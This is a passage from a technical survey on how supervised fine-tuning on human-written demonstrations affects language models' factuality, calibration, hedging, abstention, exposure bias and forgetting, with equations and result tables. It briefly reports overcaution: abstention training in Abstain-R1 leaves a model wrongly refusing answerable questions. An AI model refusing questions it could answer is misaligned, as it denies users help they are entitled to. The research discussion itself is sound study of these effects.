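| Llama 2 7B, LoRA | 0.47–0.48 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Llama 2 7B, full | 1.08 | 0.59–0.74 |
| Llama 2 70B, LoRA | 0.20–0.21 | 0.07–0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B, full | 0.72–0.74 | 0.49–0.53 |

LoRA mostly changed the openings of sentences and style words such as "typically", and left the rest close to what the base model would have written. Full fine-tuning changed predictions throughout the sentence. It also led to less factual answers. GPT-4 rated a LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples as more factual than a fully fine-tuned model trained on 326,000. However, Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, so LoRA may have done less harm partly because it changed the model less.

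Their experiment with LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples with long, detailed answers from community question-and-answer forums, comes closest to imitating human experts. After full fine-tuning on it, Llama 2 gave long answers even when it lacked the knowledge to fill them. When asked about Einstein's work after 1915, it listed a real paper followed by invented ones on the quantum theory of the zinc atom and the silver atom.

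To check whether length was the cause, the researchers had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA answers and trained a second model on them. Four experts compared the two models' responses. In 32.5% of cases, only the model trained on long answers made up facts to prolong its response. In another 18%, only that model got the core facts wrong. But none of the five categories the experts chose from covered the opposite case, in which only the model trained on short answers made things up, so the comparison can't measure how much shortening helped overall.

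Full fine-tuning also caused errors in short answers. One model answered that the longest English word was "Hooptown U.S.A.", apparently because its training data included a question about Spokane, a city with that nickname. Experts marked the false or unhelpful phrases in a sample of responses, and about 72% of those phrases appeared in the training data. Some matches could be coincidence, but the experts found that the matching examples often described similar concepts. This resembles the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found between similar names.

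### How often experts hedge

Experts do hedge in some settings. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) found in *Navigating the Grey Area* that, on question-and-answer websites in a popular pre-training dataset, expressions of uncertainty were associated with answers and expressions of certainty with questions.

The best available counts of hedging in assistant training data come from preference datasets. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four of these datasets and found expressions of uncertainty in 4.47% of the chosen answers and of certainty in 2.72%, so at least 92% contained neither. An SFT set made from such answers, like the ones Banerjee and colleagues used, would give a model few examples of hedging. Sets that experts write from scratch may differ.

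An answer can sound confident without the words "I'm certain." Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of a model's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain openings, which expressed neither certainty nor doubt, nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A model that copies an expert's plain style therefore sounds confident even when its answer is a guess.

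SFT may not cause models to make more emphatic claims. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues prompted GPT-3 models to indicate how sure they were, the base and SFT versions expressed uncertainty more often than certainty. The version trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often, possibly because human raters tend to give hedged answers lower scores.

Current assistants rarely hedge in long answers. On *UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark for expressions of uncertainty, models hedged on only about 1% of the key points in long answers. Mistral-7B hedged in about 14% of short answers.

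### Confidence in token probabilities

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy in each bin. The average gap is the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(S_b) - \text{conf}(S_b)\big|$$

Here $S_b$ is the set of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time has an ECE of 20 points.

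By this measure, token probabilities get worse after post-training. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their released assistant versions on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The error rose in all nine cases, by between half a point and 21 points. For Mistral-7B on the exam questions in MMLU, the error rose from 1.2 to 22.3 points, while accuracy stayed at about 60%.

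*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports the same pattern in six more pairs of base and assistant models. With both prompted in the same format, the error was 13 points higher on average in the assistant versions. Prompting the assistants in their usual chat format added nearly 3 more points. Most of the increase therefore comes from the training and only a little from the format.

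Developers normally give released assistants preference training as well as SFT. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated the stages by testing Olmo 2 7B on TriviaQA after each one. The calibration error was 16.3 points after SFT, 19.6 after DPO and 21.2 after reinforcement learning. When the base model scored the final model's answers, the error was 2.7 points, which suggests that most of the increase occurred during SFT.

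A model doesn't always pick up the expert's confident manner without the knowledge. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence measures on six models before and after supervised fine-tuning. The changes varied widely between measures, and sometimes a measure became much less reliable after one extra pass through the data.

This damage doesn't follow from Gao's argument, since the perfect imitator in the chapel example keeps calibrated token probabilities. But a real model trains on a limited set of answers, and it can always lower its loss on that set by moving the probabilities of the expert's tokens closer to 1. One remedy is label smoothing, which sets the target for the expert's token slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other tokens. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that it helps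 preserve calibration during SFT, though much less in some settings.

Fine-tuning can also raise a model's confidence on material the training data doesn't cover. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that models became more confident, but not more accurate, in languages absent from the fine-tuning data.

### Confidence in words

Stated confidence follows a different pattern. Proskurina and colleagues also asked each model for the probability that its chosen answer was correct. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, with the error in percentage points.

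| Benchmark | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | Stated confidence, base | Stated confidence, assistant | ECE, base | ECE, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.2 | 82.2 | 49.2 | 90.4 | 33.0 | 8.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8 | 75.9 | 46.8 | 91.1 | 24.0 | 15.9 |
| MMLU | 64.1 | 68.4 | 48.2 | 91.8 | 16.6 | 23.7 |

The assistant's average confidence was close to 91% on all three benchmarks, whether it got 82% of the questions right or 68%, so it was better calibrated on easy questions than on hard ones. The base model's average varied just as little, staying slightly under 50%, so post-training seems to have replaced one nearly constant confidence level with a higher one. The error in stated confidence fell in six of the nine cases and rose in three.

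Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence became less accurate in all six of their pairs, but their test was harder. They presented each of the four possible answers in turn as the model's own and asked how confident it was. Only one of the four answers is right, so a model that always outputs 90% has an error of $90 - 25 = 65$ points. Qwen3 4B's error was 65 points in the chat format, compared with 45 for its base model.

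Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, the average difference was 18 points. One possible reason is that the answers in demonstrations are usually right, so a model learns to treat text in the assistant's position as reliable. The study did not test this explanation, but it would be similar to the error Ortega and colleagues described, in which an imitator treats its own guess as an expert's choice.

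Tan and colleagues compared training stages and found that the error in stated confidence was largest after SFT, at 30 points, and fell to 20.5 by the end of training. The error in token probabilities rose over the same stages. Whether preference training helps or harms calibration can therefore depend on which error is measured.

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to trace where a model's stated confidence comes from. For each test question, they retrieved ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence rating. They then compared gradients to estimate which group had more influence on the model's rating. For OLMo 2 13B, the examples about confidence had more influence, which suggests that the model was partly copying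 how people talk about confidence. For OLMo 2 7B, the examples about the subject had more influence, so the result may not generalize across models.

### Why adding "I don't know" isn't enough

If developers ask experts to write "I don't know" more often, those answers will show what the expert doesn't know rather than what the model doesn't know. The model can match them only by learning which kinds of questions experts tend to leave unanswered.

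Suppose an expert can't answer 30% of questions about village chapels, and the model has no way to predict which ones. If the model imitates the expert perfectly, it will abstain on every question with probability 0.3, whether or not it could answer correctly.

If the model always picks its most probable token, whether it says "I don't know" depends on the expert's style. For example, if the expert answers in full sentences such as "The chapel opened in 1887", the first token might be "The" with probability 0.7 and "I", for "I don't know", with probability 0.3. The model then always starts with "The" and has to supply a year, however unsure it is of the date. If the expert's answers consist only of a year, "I" competes directly with each candidate year. A best guess with a credence of 0.4 gets a probability of $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$, which is less than 0.3, so the model says "I don't know".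 If the model is sure of the year, that year gets 0.7 and the model outputs it.

Experiments show that fine-tuning on abstention examples can leave a model refusing too often or too rarely. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), extra SFT on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions produced the best refusals on unanswerable ones. But the model also did worse on answerable questions and wrongly refused more of them than the other trained versions did. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), models fine-tuned to abstain still answered too many unanswerable questions about time.

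The effect of SFT on abstention also depends on the type of question. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1, after each stage of training. SFT made it better at abstaining in most of the benchmark's scenarios but much worse when the question left out necessary information. These tests mostly concern questions that nobody could answer as asked, and a model can learn to recognize those without learning to recognize gaps in its own knowledge.

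Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment showed that a model can learn when to say "I don't know" if the training examples with that answer match the gaps in its own knowledge. *R-Tuning* (2023) likewise labeled each training example "I am sure" or "I am unsure" according to what the model itself knew.

### Uncertainty the model doesn't express

Such matching can work only if the model has some internal sign of what it has learned. Results from Shi and colleagues' classifiers suggested that this sign can survive fine-tuning.

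Tan and colleagues found that much of the lost calibration could also be recovered. They fitted a linear map from the fine-tuned model's final-layer activations to the base model's, without information about which answers were right, then used the base model's output layer to get token probabilities. For Olmo 2 after SFT, this cut the calibration error on TriviaQA from 16.3 to 5.8 points. A linear map can only use information already in the activations, so SFT can't have erased most of the information needed for calibration.

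A model's stated confidence can also differ from what its token probabilities indicate. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities is a much better guide to which answers are correct. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that a model's activations represent calibration and stated confidence in unrelated directions. If so, a model can contain useful information about its chance of being right that has little effect on the confidence it reports.

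This suggests that part of the problem is how the model expresses itself, and that training could tie its wording to a signal it already has. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes this approach, adding hedges that match the model's own measured confidence and leaving its factual claims unchanged.

However, the internal signal is less reliable on harder questions, where even the base model is often confident and wrong. On Natural Questions, Tan and colleagues' map reduced the final Olmo 2 model's error from 44 points to 27, and using the base model directly still left an error of 23. So a model that accurately reported its internal confidence would still mislead users there.

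## What goes wrong because the text was written by a person and not by the model?

Human-written demonstrations can cause problems even when they contain no facts that are new to the model. During training, the model always continues the expert's text, but in use it continues its own, including any mistakes. This mismatch seems to do little harm to the fluency of ordinary prose, but it can lead a model to make up reasons for a wrong answer. People also use wording to which the model assigns low probability, and learning to reproduce it can change the model more than the task requires. This mismatch in wording is linked to lost skills and, on weaker evidence, to lost facts.

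### The cost of one slip

Suppose that at each token, a model has a 0.1% chance of making an error the expert would not have made. In a 500-token answer, the chance of at least one such error is $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%. The average number of errors is only 0.5, so the quality of the answer depends mainly on what the model does after making one.

A demonstration contains only the expert's text, so SFT gives the model no practice at continuing after its own slips. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a bound on how much harm this can do, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in earlier work. Let $\epsilon$ be the imitator's average error rate on the expert's text, $T$ the number of steps, and $J$ the expected total cost when each step costs between 0 and 1. For an imitator $\hat\pi$ and an expert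 $\pi^*$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

$T^2\epsilon$ has one factor of $T$ because the model can make a mistake at any of $T$ steps, and another because one mistake can cause errors at up to $T$ steps. In the example, $T^2\epsilon$ is 250 wrong tokens, but the actual number depends on how quickly the model recovers.

| After a slip | Average number of wrong tokens in 500 |
|---|---|
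| The model recovers at once | 0.5 |
| The next nine tokens are also wrong | about 5 |
| Every later token is wrong | about 107 |

Ross and Bagnell's remedy for this problem evolved into DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. It collects the expert's advice on situations that the learner has got itself into:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it reaches.
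3. Ask the expert what they would do in each one.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

With enough rounds of DAgger, the extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon_N$, where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the situations collected, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. If an expert could correct a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. In a car-racing game used as one of the tests, an expert who stays on the track never demonstrates how to steer back onto it, but with DAgger the expert provides those corrections once the learner has driven off.

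To show a language model how to correct its own mistakes, a contractor would have to continue the model's unfinished answers. If the model had written "The chapel opened in 1878", a contractor who knew the date might continue, "Sorry, that's wrong. It opened in 1887." Ordinary demonstrations probably contain few such corrections, because writers fix their mistakes before handing in the text.

### Whether errors build up in practice

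Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model on human text and having it generate from its own text. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured it in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and let it continue up to 512 tokens. They used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the expert, and scored each step by how much the two models' predictions differed.

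The total error grew faster than the length of the text, at a reported near-quadratic rate, but the extra error was far below the worst case. At the quadratic bound, a 500-token text would have almost 50,000% more error than it would if errors did not build up. The measured excess was 61% when the model always picked its most probable token, 39% with ordinary sampling and 25% with more random sampling. The model was the same each time, so the differences came from how it chose its tokens.

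A developer who watches only the loss on human text would miss the model's errors on its own text. That loss correlated almost perfectly (0.9997) with the error per token on human text, but only weakly (0.40) with the error per token on the model's own text.

An earlier study found a much smaller effect. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Wikipedia text and had it continue both real passages and passages it had generated. Automatic scores for the continuations differed by about 1%, and the gap didn't widen as the passages grew from 20 to 60 tokens. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave the continuations an average quality score of 3.61 after 60 tokens of real text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of model text.

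He and colleagues also scrambled the words of real passages and had the model continue them. The continuations got worse at first, then improved as the model wrote more, an effect they call self-recovery. A slip in ordinary prose therefore seems closer to the first two rows of the table than to the last.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement. Arora and colleagues used longer texts, and the largest errors they found came from methods that favor the most probable tokens, which sometimes left GPT-2 stuck repeating a sentence. The 2019 experiments mostly used ordinary sampling, which makes such loops less likely.

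The human raters judged whether a continuation was grammatical, informative and logical, but neither study measured whether it was true. One sample about Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam described him flying Mitsubishi Zeros, which were Japanese fighters. A model can recover its fluency after a false statement without correcting it, and the most fluent continuation may agree with the mistake.

### Defending a wrong answer

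In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied what language models say after a factual mistake. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. When asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is 9,685, and when the researchers asked separately, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

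In separate conversations, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims it had made to support its wrong answers, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These figures may overstate what the models knew, because every claim in the check was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well. Still, they suggest that many of the false claims came from the model's commitment to its first answer rather than a gap in its knowledge. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers a compatible explanation, that a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the model's association with the error.

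Both models gave "yes" or "no" as their first token more than 95% of the time. People often write this way too, but usually after working out the answer, and a demonstration that begins "No, because..." leaves out that work. A model that copies the format must choose "yes" or "no" in a single step, before giving reasons. A single step is too little computation to test a large number for primality. The imitator in Ortega and colleagues' game with the boxes makes a similar mistake.

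Zhang and colleagues suspected that instruction-tuned models pick up this order from human language, but they didn't test this by varying the training data. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also gone through preference training, so we can't tell from the experiment how much SFT contributed.

ChatGPT was wrong about 60% of the time overall and GPT-4 about 83%. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the models got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. But false steps in the reasoning could still lead to more false claims. In 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, it made a claim that it could recognize as false when asked about it separately.

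Zhang and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning on examples that contain a wrong solution, an apology and then the right solution. This would provide some of the corrections that DAgger collects. But developers would need to exclude the wrong solution from the loss, or they would train the model to produce it.

### When long answers cost no more

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate per step as given, so in the 39% example it stays at 0.1% however long the answers are. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra studied how the error rate depends on the demonstrations, and found that total error need not grow with the square of the answer's length.

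Their main result concerns an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. After training on $n$ demonstrations with the logarithmic loss that SFT uses, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$\text{expected reward lost} \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$R$ is the most reward one answer can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The formula doesn't include the answer's length. If a grader gives one mark for the whole answer, $R$ is 1, and long answers need no more demonstrations than short ones. If every token can earn a mark, $R$ equals the length, so the loss grows linearly with the length, not quadratically.

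The proof relies on the model's text being identical to the expert's until the first slip. The chance that the model slips somewhere in its own answer therefore equals the chance that it would differ somewhere from the expert's answer, and training on the expert's text reduces both. Longer demonstrations also contain more tokens to learn from, so the error rate per token can fall as the answers get longer.

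The result requires that the learner use the same weights at every step, as language models do, and that some setting of those weights reproduce the expert exactly. If no setting does, the remaining error can again multiply with length, depending on how the model falls short.

Human writers don't always do the same thing, as the condition requires, because even one person rarely words an answer the same way twice. When the expert varies, the reward lost can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. If every token earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the answer's length. An expert who looks up facts also appears variable to a model that isn't given the source, because the dates in similar answers seem to change at random.

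Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walker, an Atari game and other tasks. Longer runs didn't make the imitator noticeably worse in the walker or the game. Length also made little difference overall in a small language task about closing brackets in the right order, though the results were less clear. The expert in each experiment was a neural network with the same architecture as the imitator, so the imitator could represent its behavior exactly, which isn't guaranteed when the expert is a human.

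Asking the expert to correct the learner doesn't always help. Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method beats ordinary imitation across all problems that meet their conditions, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about DAgger. But interaction can help a great deal on particular problems. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step task in which the expert's first move is very complicated, but a simple second move can correct any mistake. Ordinary imitation needs many demonstrations to learn the first move, whereas DAgger soon learns the second, so it doesn't need to copy the first.

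An expert's choice among several correct phrasings may be hard to predict and make no difference to the reader, but the SFT loss still trains the model to match it.

### Why likelihood training spreads probability

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the expert's distribution over answers $P$ and the model's distribution $p$, it comes in two forms:

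$$\underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,p) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{p(x)}}_{\text{forward}} \qquad \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,P) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{P(x)}}_{\text{reverse}}$$

Forward KL averages over what the expert writes, so it is large when the model gives very little probability to an answer the expert often gives. Reverse KL averages over what the model writes, so it is large when the model often gives answers the expert almost never would. The 2019 exposure-bias paper shows that minimizing the SFT loss is the same as minimizing forward KL, since the two differ only by a term that depends on the expert alone.

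In the next example, which uses invented probabilities, the expert solves an equation by factoring half the time and by a formula the other half, and almost never mixes up the two methods. One imperfect imitator uses both methods but often mixes them up, while another nearly always factors.

| | Expert | Covers both methods | Nearly always factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves by factoring | 0.4995 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
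| Solves by the formula | 0.4995 | 0.40 | 0.019 |
| Mixes up the methods | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Forward KL | | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.88 | 0.60 |

SFT selects the imitator that covers both methods, even though a fifth of its answers are useless. Minimizing reverse KL selects the one that nearly always factors. A model that could copy the expert perfectly would score zero on both measures, so the choice between them matters only when the model can't.

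The writer's distribution also determines how training changes the model. For a given piece of preceding text, averaging the SFT gradient over the writer's possible next tokens gives an update to the score of token $j$ in proportion to

$$P_j - p_j$$

where $P_j$ is the probability that the writer uses the token and $p_j$ is the model's probability. If the model wrote the text, these are equal and the average update is zero. Training on the model's own samples therefore changes it systematically only if developers select among them, for example by keeping the correct ones. If a person wrote the text, differences in wording also change the model, even where its own wording was just as good. As with "1887" in the chapel example, the largest updates come from tokens that the model finds unlikely.

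### The same questions answered by people and by models

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) kept the questions the same and changed who wrote the answers. They fine-tuned two assistants, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B, on human-written solutions or on solutions from GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. The training sets included GSM8K (school mathematics problems), a set of algebra problems, and ECQA (commonsense questions with written explanations), each with 1,000 training examples. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

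| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Before training | Human answers | GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | GSM8K | GSM8K | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 |
| Mistral | Algebra | Algebra | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 |
| Mistral | ECQA | ECQA | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| Llama 2 | GSM8K | GSM8K | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 |
| Mistral | Algebra | GSM8K | 41.3 | 26.4 | 55.3 |
| Mistral | ECQA | GSM8K | 41.3 | 25.8 | 46.2 |
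| Llama 2 | ECQA | GSM8K | 35.0 | 13.2 | 37.9 |

The last three rows show accuracy on a skill the models were not trained on. Llama 2 lost more than half its accuracy on school mathematics after training on human explanations of commonsense questions, but improved slightly after training on GPT-4's explanations of the same questions. But model-written answers didn't always protect other skills. When Llama 2 was trained on a small set of programming problems at a higher learning rate, its GSM8K score fell to 12.5% with GPT-4's solutions and 7.1% with human ones.

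Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. Before training, both models had lower perplexity on text from language models than on human solutions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means the text was more predictable to the model.

Model-written solutions also tend to be more detailed. GPT-4's algebra solutions averaged 327 tokens, about twice the length of the human ones. To test whether detail explained the advantage of GPT-4's solutions, the researchers had GPT-4 expand the human solutions step by step. The expanded versions were even longer, at 484 tokens, but Mistral reached only 22.3% accuracy with them, compared with 30.2% with GPT-4's own solutions, so detail alone doesn't explain the advantage. But GPT-4 may also choose methods that are easier for another model to follow, in which case the solutions would differ in content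 as well as wording.

GPT-4's text is off-policy for Mistral, so these results don't show that a model learns best from its own text. The models tested were also already fine-tuned as assistants, and earlier training on model-written text could have made GPT-4's style familiar to them.

A cleaner way to separate wording from content is to have the model rewrite the expert's answers in its own words before training on them. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) proposes a method of this kind for a model that has already had general SFT. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation instead keeps the original answers and penalizes changes in the model's predictions. Rewriting can't close a gap in knowledge, since a rewritten answer about the chapel still contains a date the model doesn't know.

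### Forgetting and distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and was rewarded only for correct ones, while in SFT it learned from answers from an outside source. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and a programming test.

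With reinforcement learning, scores on the other benchmarks stayed nearly constant as the model got better at the new task. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task, but its scores on the other benchmarks fell much more, especially after training on mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task. It explained 71% of the variance in forgetting in the language models. In a much smaller network, it explained 96%, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58%.

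The smaller network's task shows why some correct answers can do more damage than others. The network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must name any even digit if the image is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. For an image of a 4, the answers 2 and 8 are equally correct. Reinforcement learning lets the network keep giving whichever correct answers it is already likely to give, but SFT can force it to give others.

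Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would change the network's behavior least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning preserved old skills just as well as reinforcement learning did. The damage therefore depends on which answers SFT uses, and an expert who doesn't know how the model tends to answer has no way to choose the least disruptive ones.

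Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which SFT cannot do directly. To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers trained the model to imitate only its own correct answers, drawing new samples as it learned. It kept its old skills about as well as a model that was also trained to avoid wrong answers. A model trained with an off-policy method that used wrong answers forgot about as much as one trained with SFT, so the source of the text mattered more than the use of wrong answers.

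A short calculation shows why selecting from the model's own answers changes it so little. Suppose the model already answers a question correctly 40% of the time. Discarding its wrong answers and scaling up the rest produces a distribution that is always right, at a KL divergence from the original of

$$-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$$

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that are always right, the closest to the original model is the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers and rescaled. If an expert always gives one particular correct answer, and the original model gave that answer with probability 0.02, copying the expert perfectly moves the model to a divergence of $-\ln 0.02$, or about 3.9. The proof uses $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, where $\pi$ is the new distribution and $\pi_0$ the original. The reverse, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, predicted forgetting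 best, but in the small network the direction used in the proof predicted it almost as well, explaining 93% of the variance.

How far a model moves from its original predictions doesn't fully explain forgetting. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the model had to learn, with near certainty, an arbitrary country for each invented place name or random identifier. Both tasks probably moved it far from its original predictions on the new questions, yet the invented names caused far more forgetting. Distance on the new task may predict how much forgetting different training methods cause on one dataset, while resemblance between old and new facts may matter more across datasets. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why moving further on a new task disrupts old skills, but they suggest interference and limited capacity as possible reasons. They also measured average benchmark scores,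 which can't show whether a model lost particular facts or made up more false ones.

### Letting the model write while a teacher corrects it

On-policy distillation resembles DAgger with a language model in place of the human expert. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a process in which the student model writes an answer and the teacher scores that answer. The student therefore learns from contexts it produces itself and gets feedback on each token instead of one reward at the end.

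Distillation normally requires a stronger teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses demonstrations for this purpose, while a related method uses feedback such as error messages. Writing $c$ for the extra information, a typical loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

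The student writes $y$ without access to $c$, and training moves its prediction at each token towards the teacher's. A human expert can supply the content through $c$ while the model supplies the wording, which addresses both mismatches.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* notes the claim that on-policy self-distillation lets models learn new tasks with almost no forgetting, but this is not yet settled. *iSDFT* (2026), which presents a newer self-distillation method, cites a 2026 paper on the limits of the approach.

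Even if it prevents forgetting, self-distillation can bring back the problem of the informed expert. A teacher with the chapel's opening date in its prompt knows something that the student doesn't. The type of KL divergence then affects how often the student abstains. With forward KL, the ideal student gives each answer its average probability across the possible dates, as in Gao's argument. With reverse KL, it uses a geometric average:

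$$q(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_h P(h) \ln P(x \mid h)\Big)$$

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.97 to the date in its prompt, 0.005 to each of the other three dates, and 0.015 to "I don't know". With the same credences as before, the ideal students behave as follows.

| Answer | Student trained with forward KL | Student trained with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 1878 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
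| 1891 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 1902 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| "I don't know" | 0.015 | 0.15 |

Reverse KL makes abstention about ten times as likely, because a teacher with one date in its prompt assigns every other date a very low probability, and never assigns quite as low a probability to "I don't know". The student still names a year 85% of the time, so on-policy training can match the model's contexts and wording and still teach it to guess.

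### Skills the model never samples

A model can't learn from its own correct answers if it never produces any. If it finds a certain kind of proof once in a million attempts, its chance of finding even one in 1,000 attempts is about 0.1%. If all 1,000 fail, they get the same reward, and a method that compares attempts has nothing to reinforce.

SFT raises the probability of each token in a demonstration, whether or not the model would have generated it, and its updates are largest where the model assigns the text the lowest probability. This can erode the model's existing skills, but it also lets the model learn from an expert who can do something it can't, such as write a proof.

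The same limit applies to facts. If Gekhman and colleagues graded a fact as Unknown, the model would rarely produce a correct answer for training to reward. SFT on the true answer can teach the fact directly, but their experiments found that this risks forgetting.

A model must also change a lot to learn something it almost never produces, whoever writes the text. In the earlier calculation, a model that was right 40% of the time could become always right at a divergence of 0.92. For the one-in-a-million proof, the minimum divergence is $-\ln 10^{-6}$, or about 13.8. If distance from the original model predicts forgetting here too, some forgetting may be hard to avoid.

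DAgger typically begins with the expert's own demonstrations and then moves to situations that the learner produces. A language model can likewise start with human text for a skill it lacks, then switch to its own attempts once some of them succeed. This limits training on human text, which is the most disruptive kind, to what only an expert can provide.

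## Can the demonstrations be changed so that they do less harm?

Developers can reduce the harm to some extent by finding out what the base model knows before they fine-tune it, then changing the demonstrations so that they state only those facts. This method is called knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. In the most detailed test so far, it removed more than three-quarters of a model's false claims about people, but it also removed half of the true ones, and the model declined to answer half of the questions.

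Suppose an expert writes that a village chapel is Methodist, stands beside the river and opened in 1887, and the base model has learned all of this except the date. Developers can replace the expert's answer with one the model generates, on the assumption that it will include only facts the model has learned. Or they can delete the date from the expert's answer. Kaplan and colleagues leave the answers unchanged and instead limit how training changes the model, by freezing some weights or by self-distillation.

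### Letting the model write the answers

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) began *FLAME* with a small experiment on biographies. They had the base model Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents in its prompt. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set, then asked both copies for biographies of 183 other people. They scored these with FActScore, which splits a text into short claims and gives the percentage that a reference source supports.

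| Who wrote the biographies | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Copy trained on biographies written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Copy trained on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

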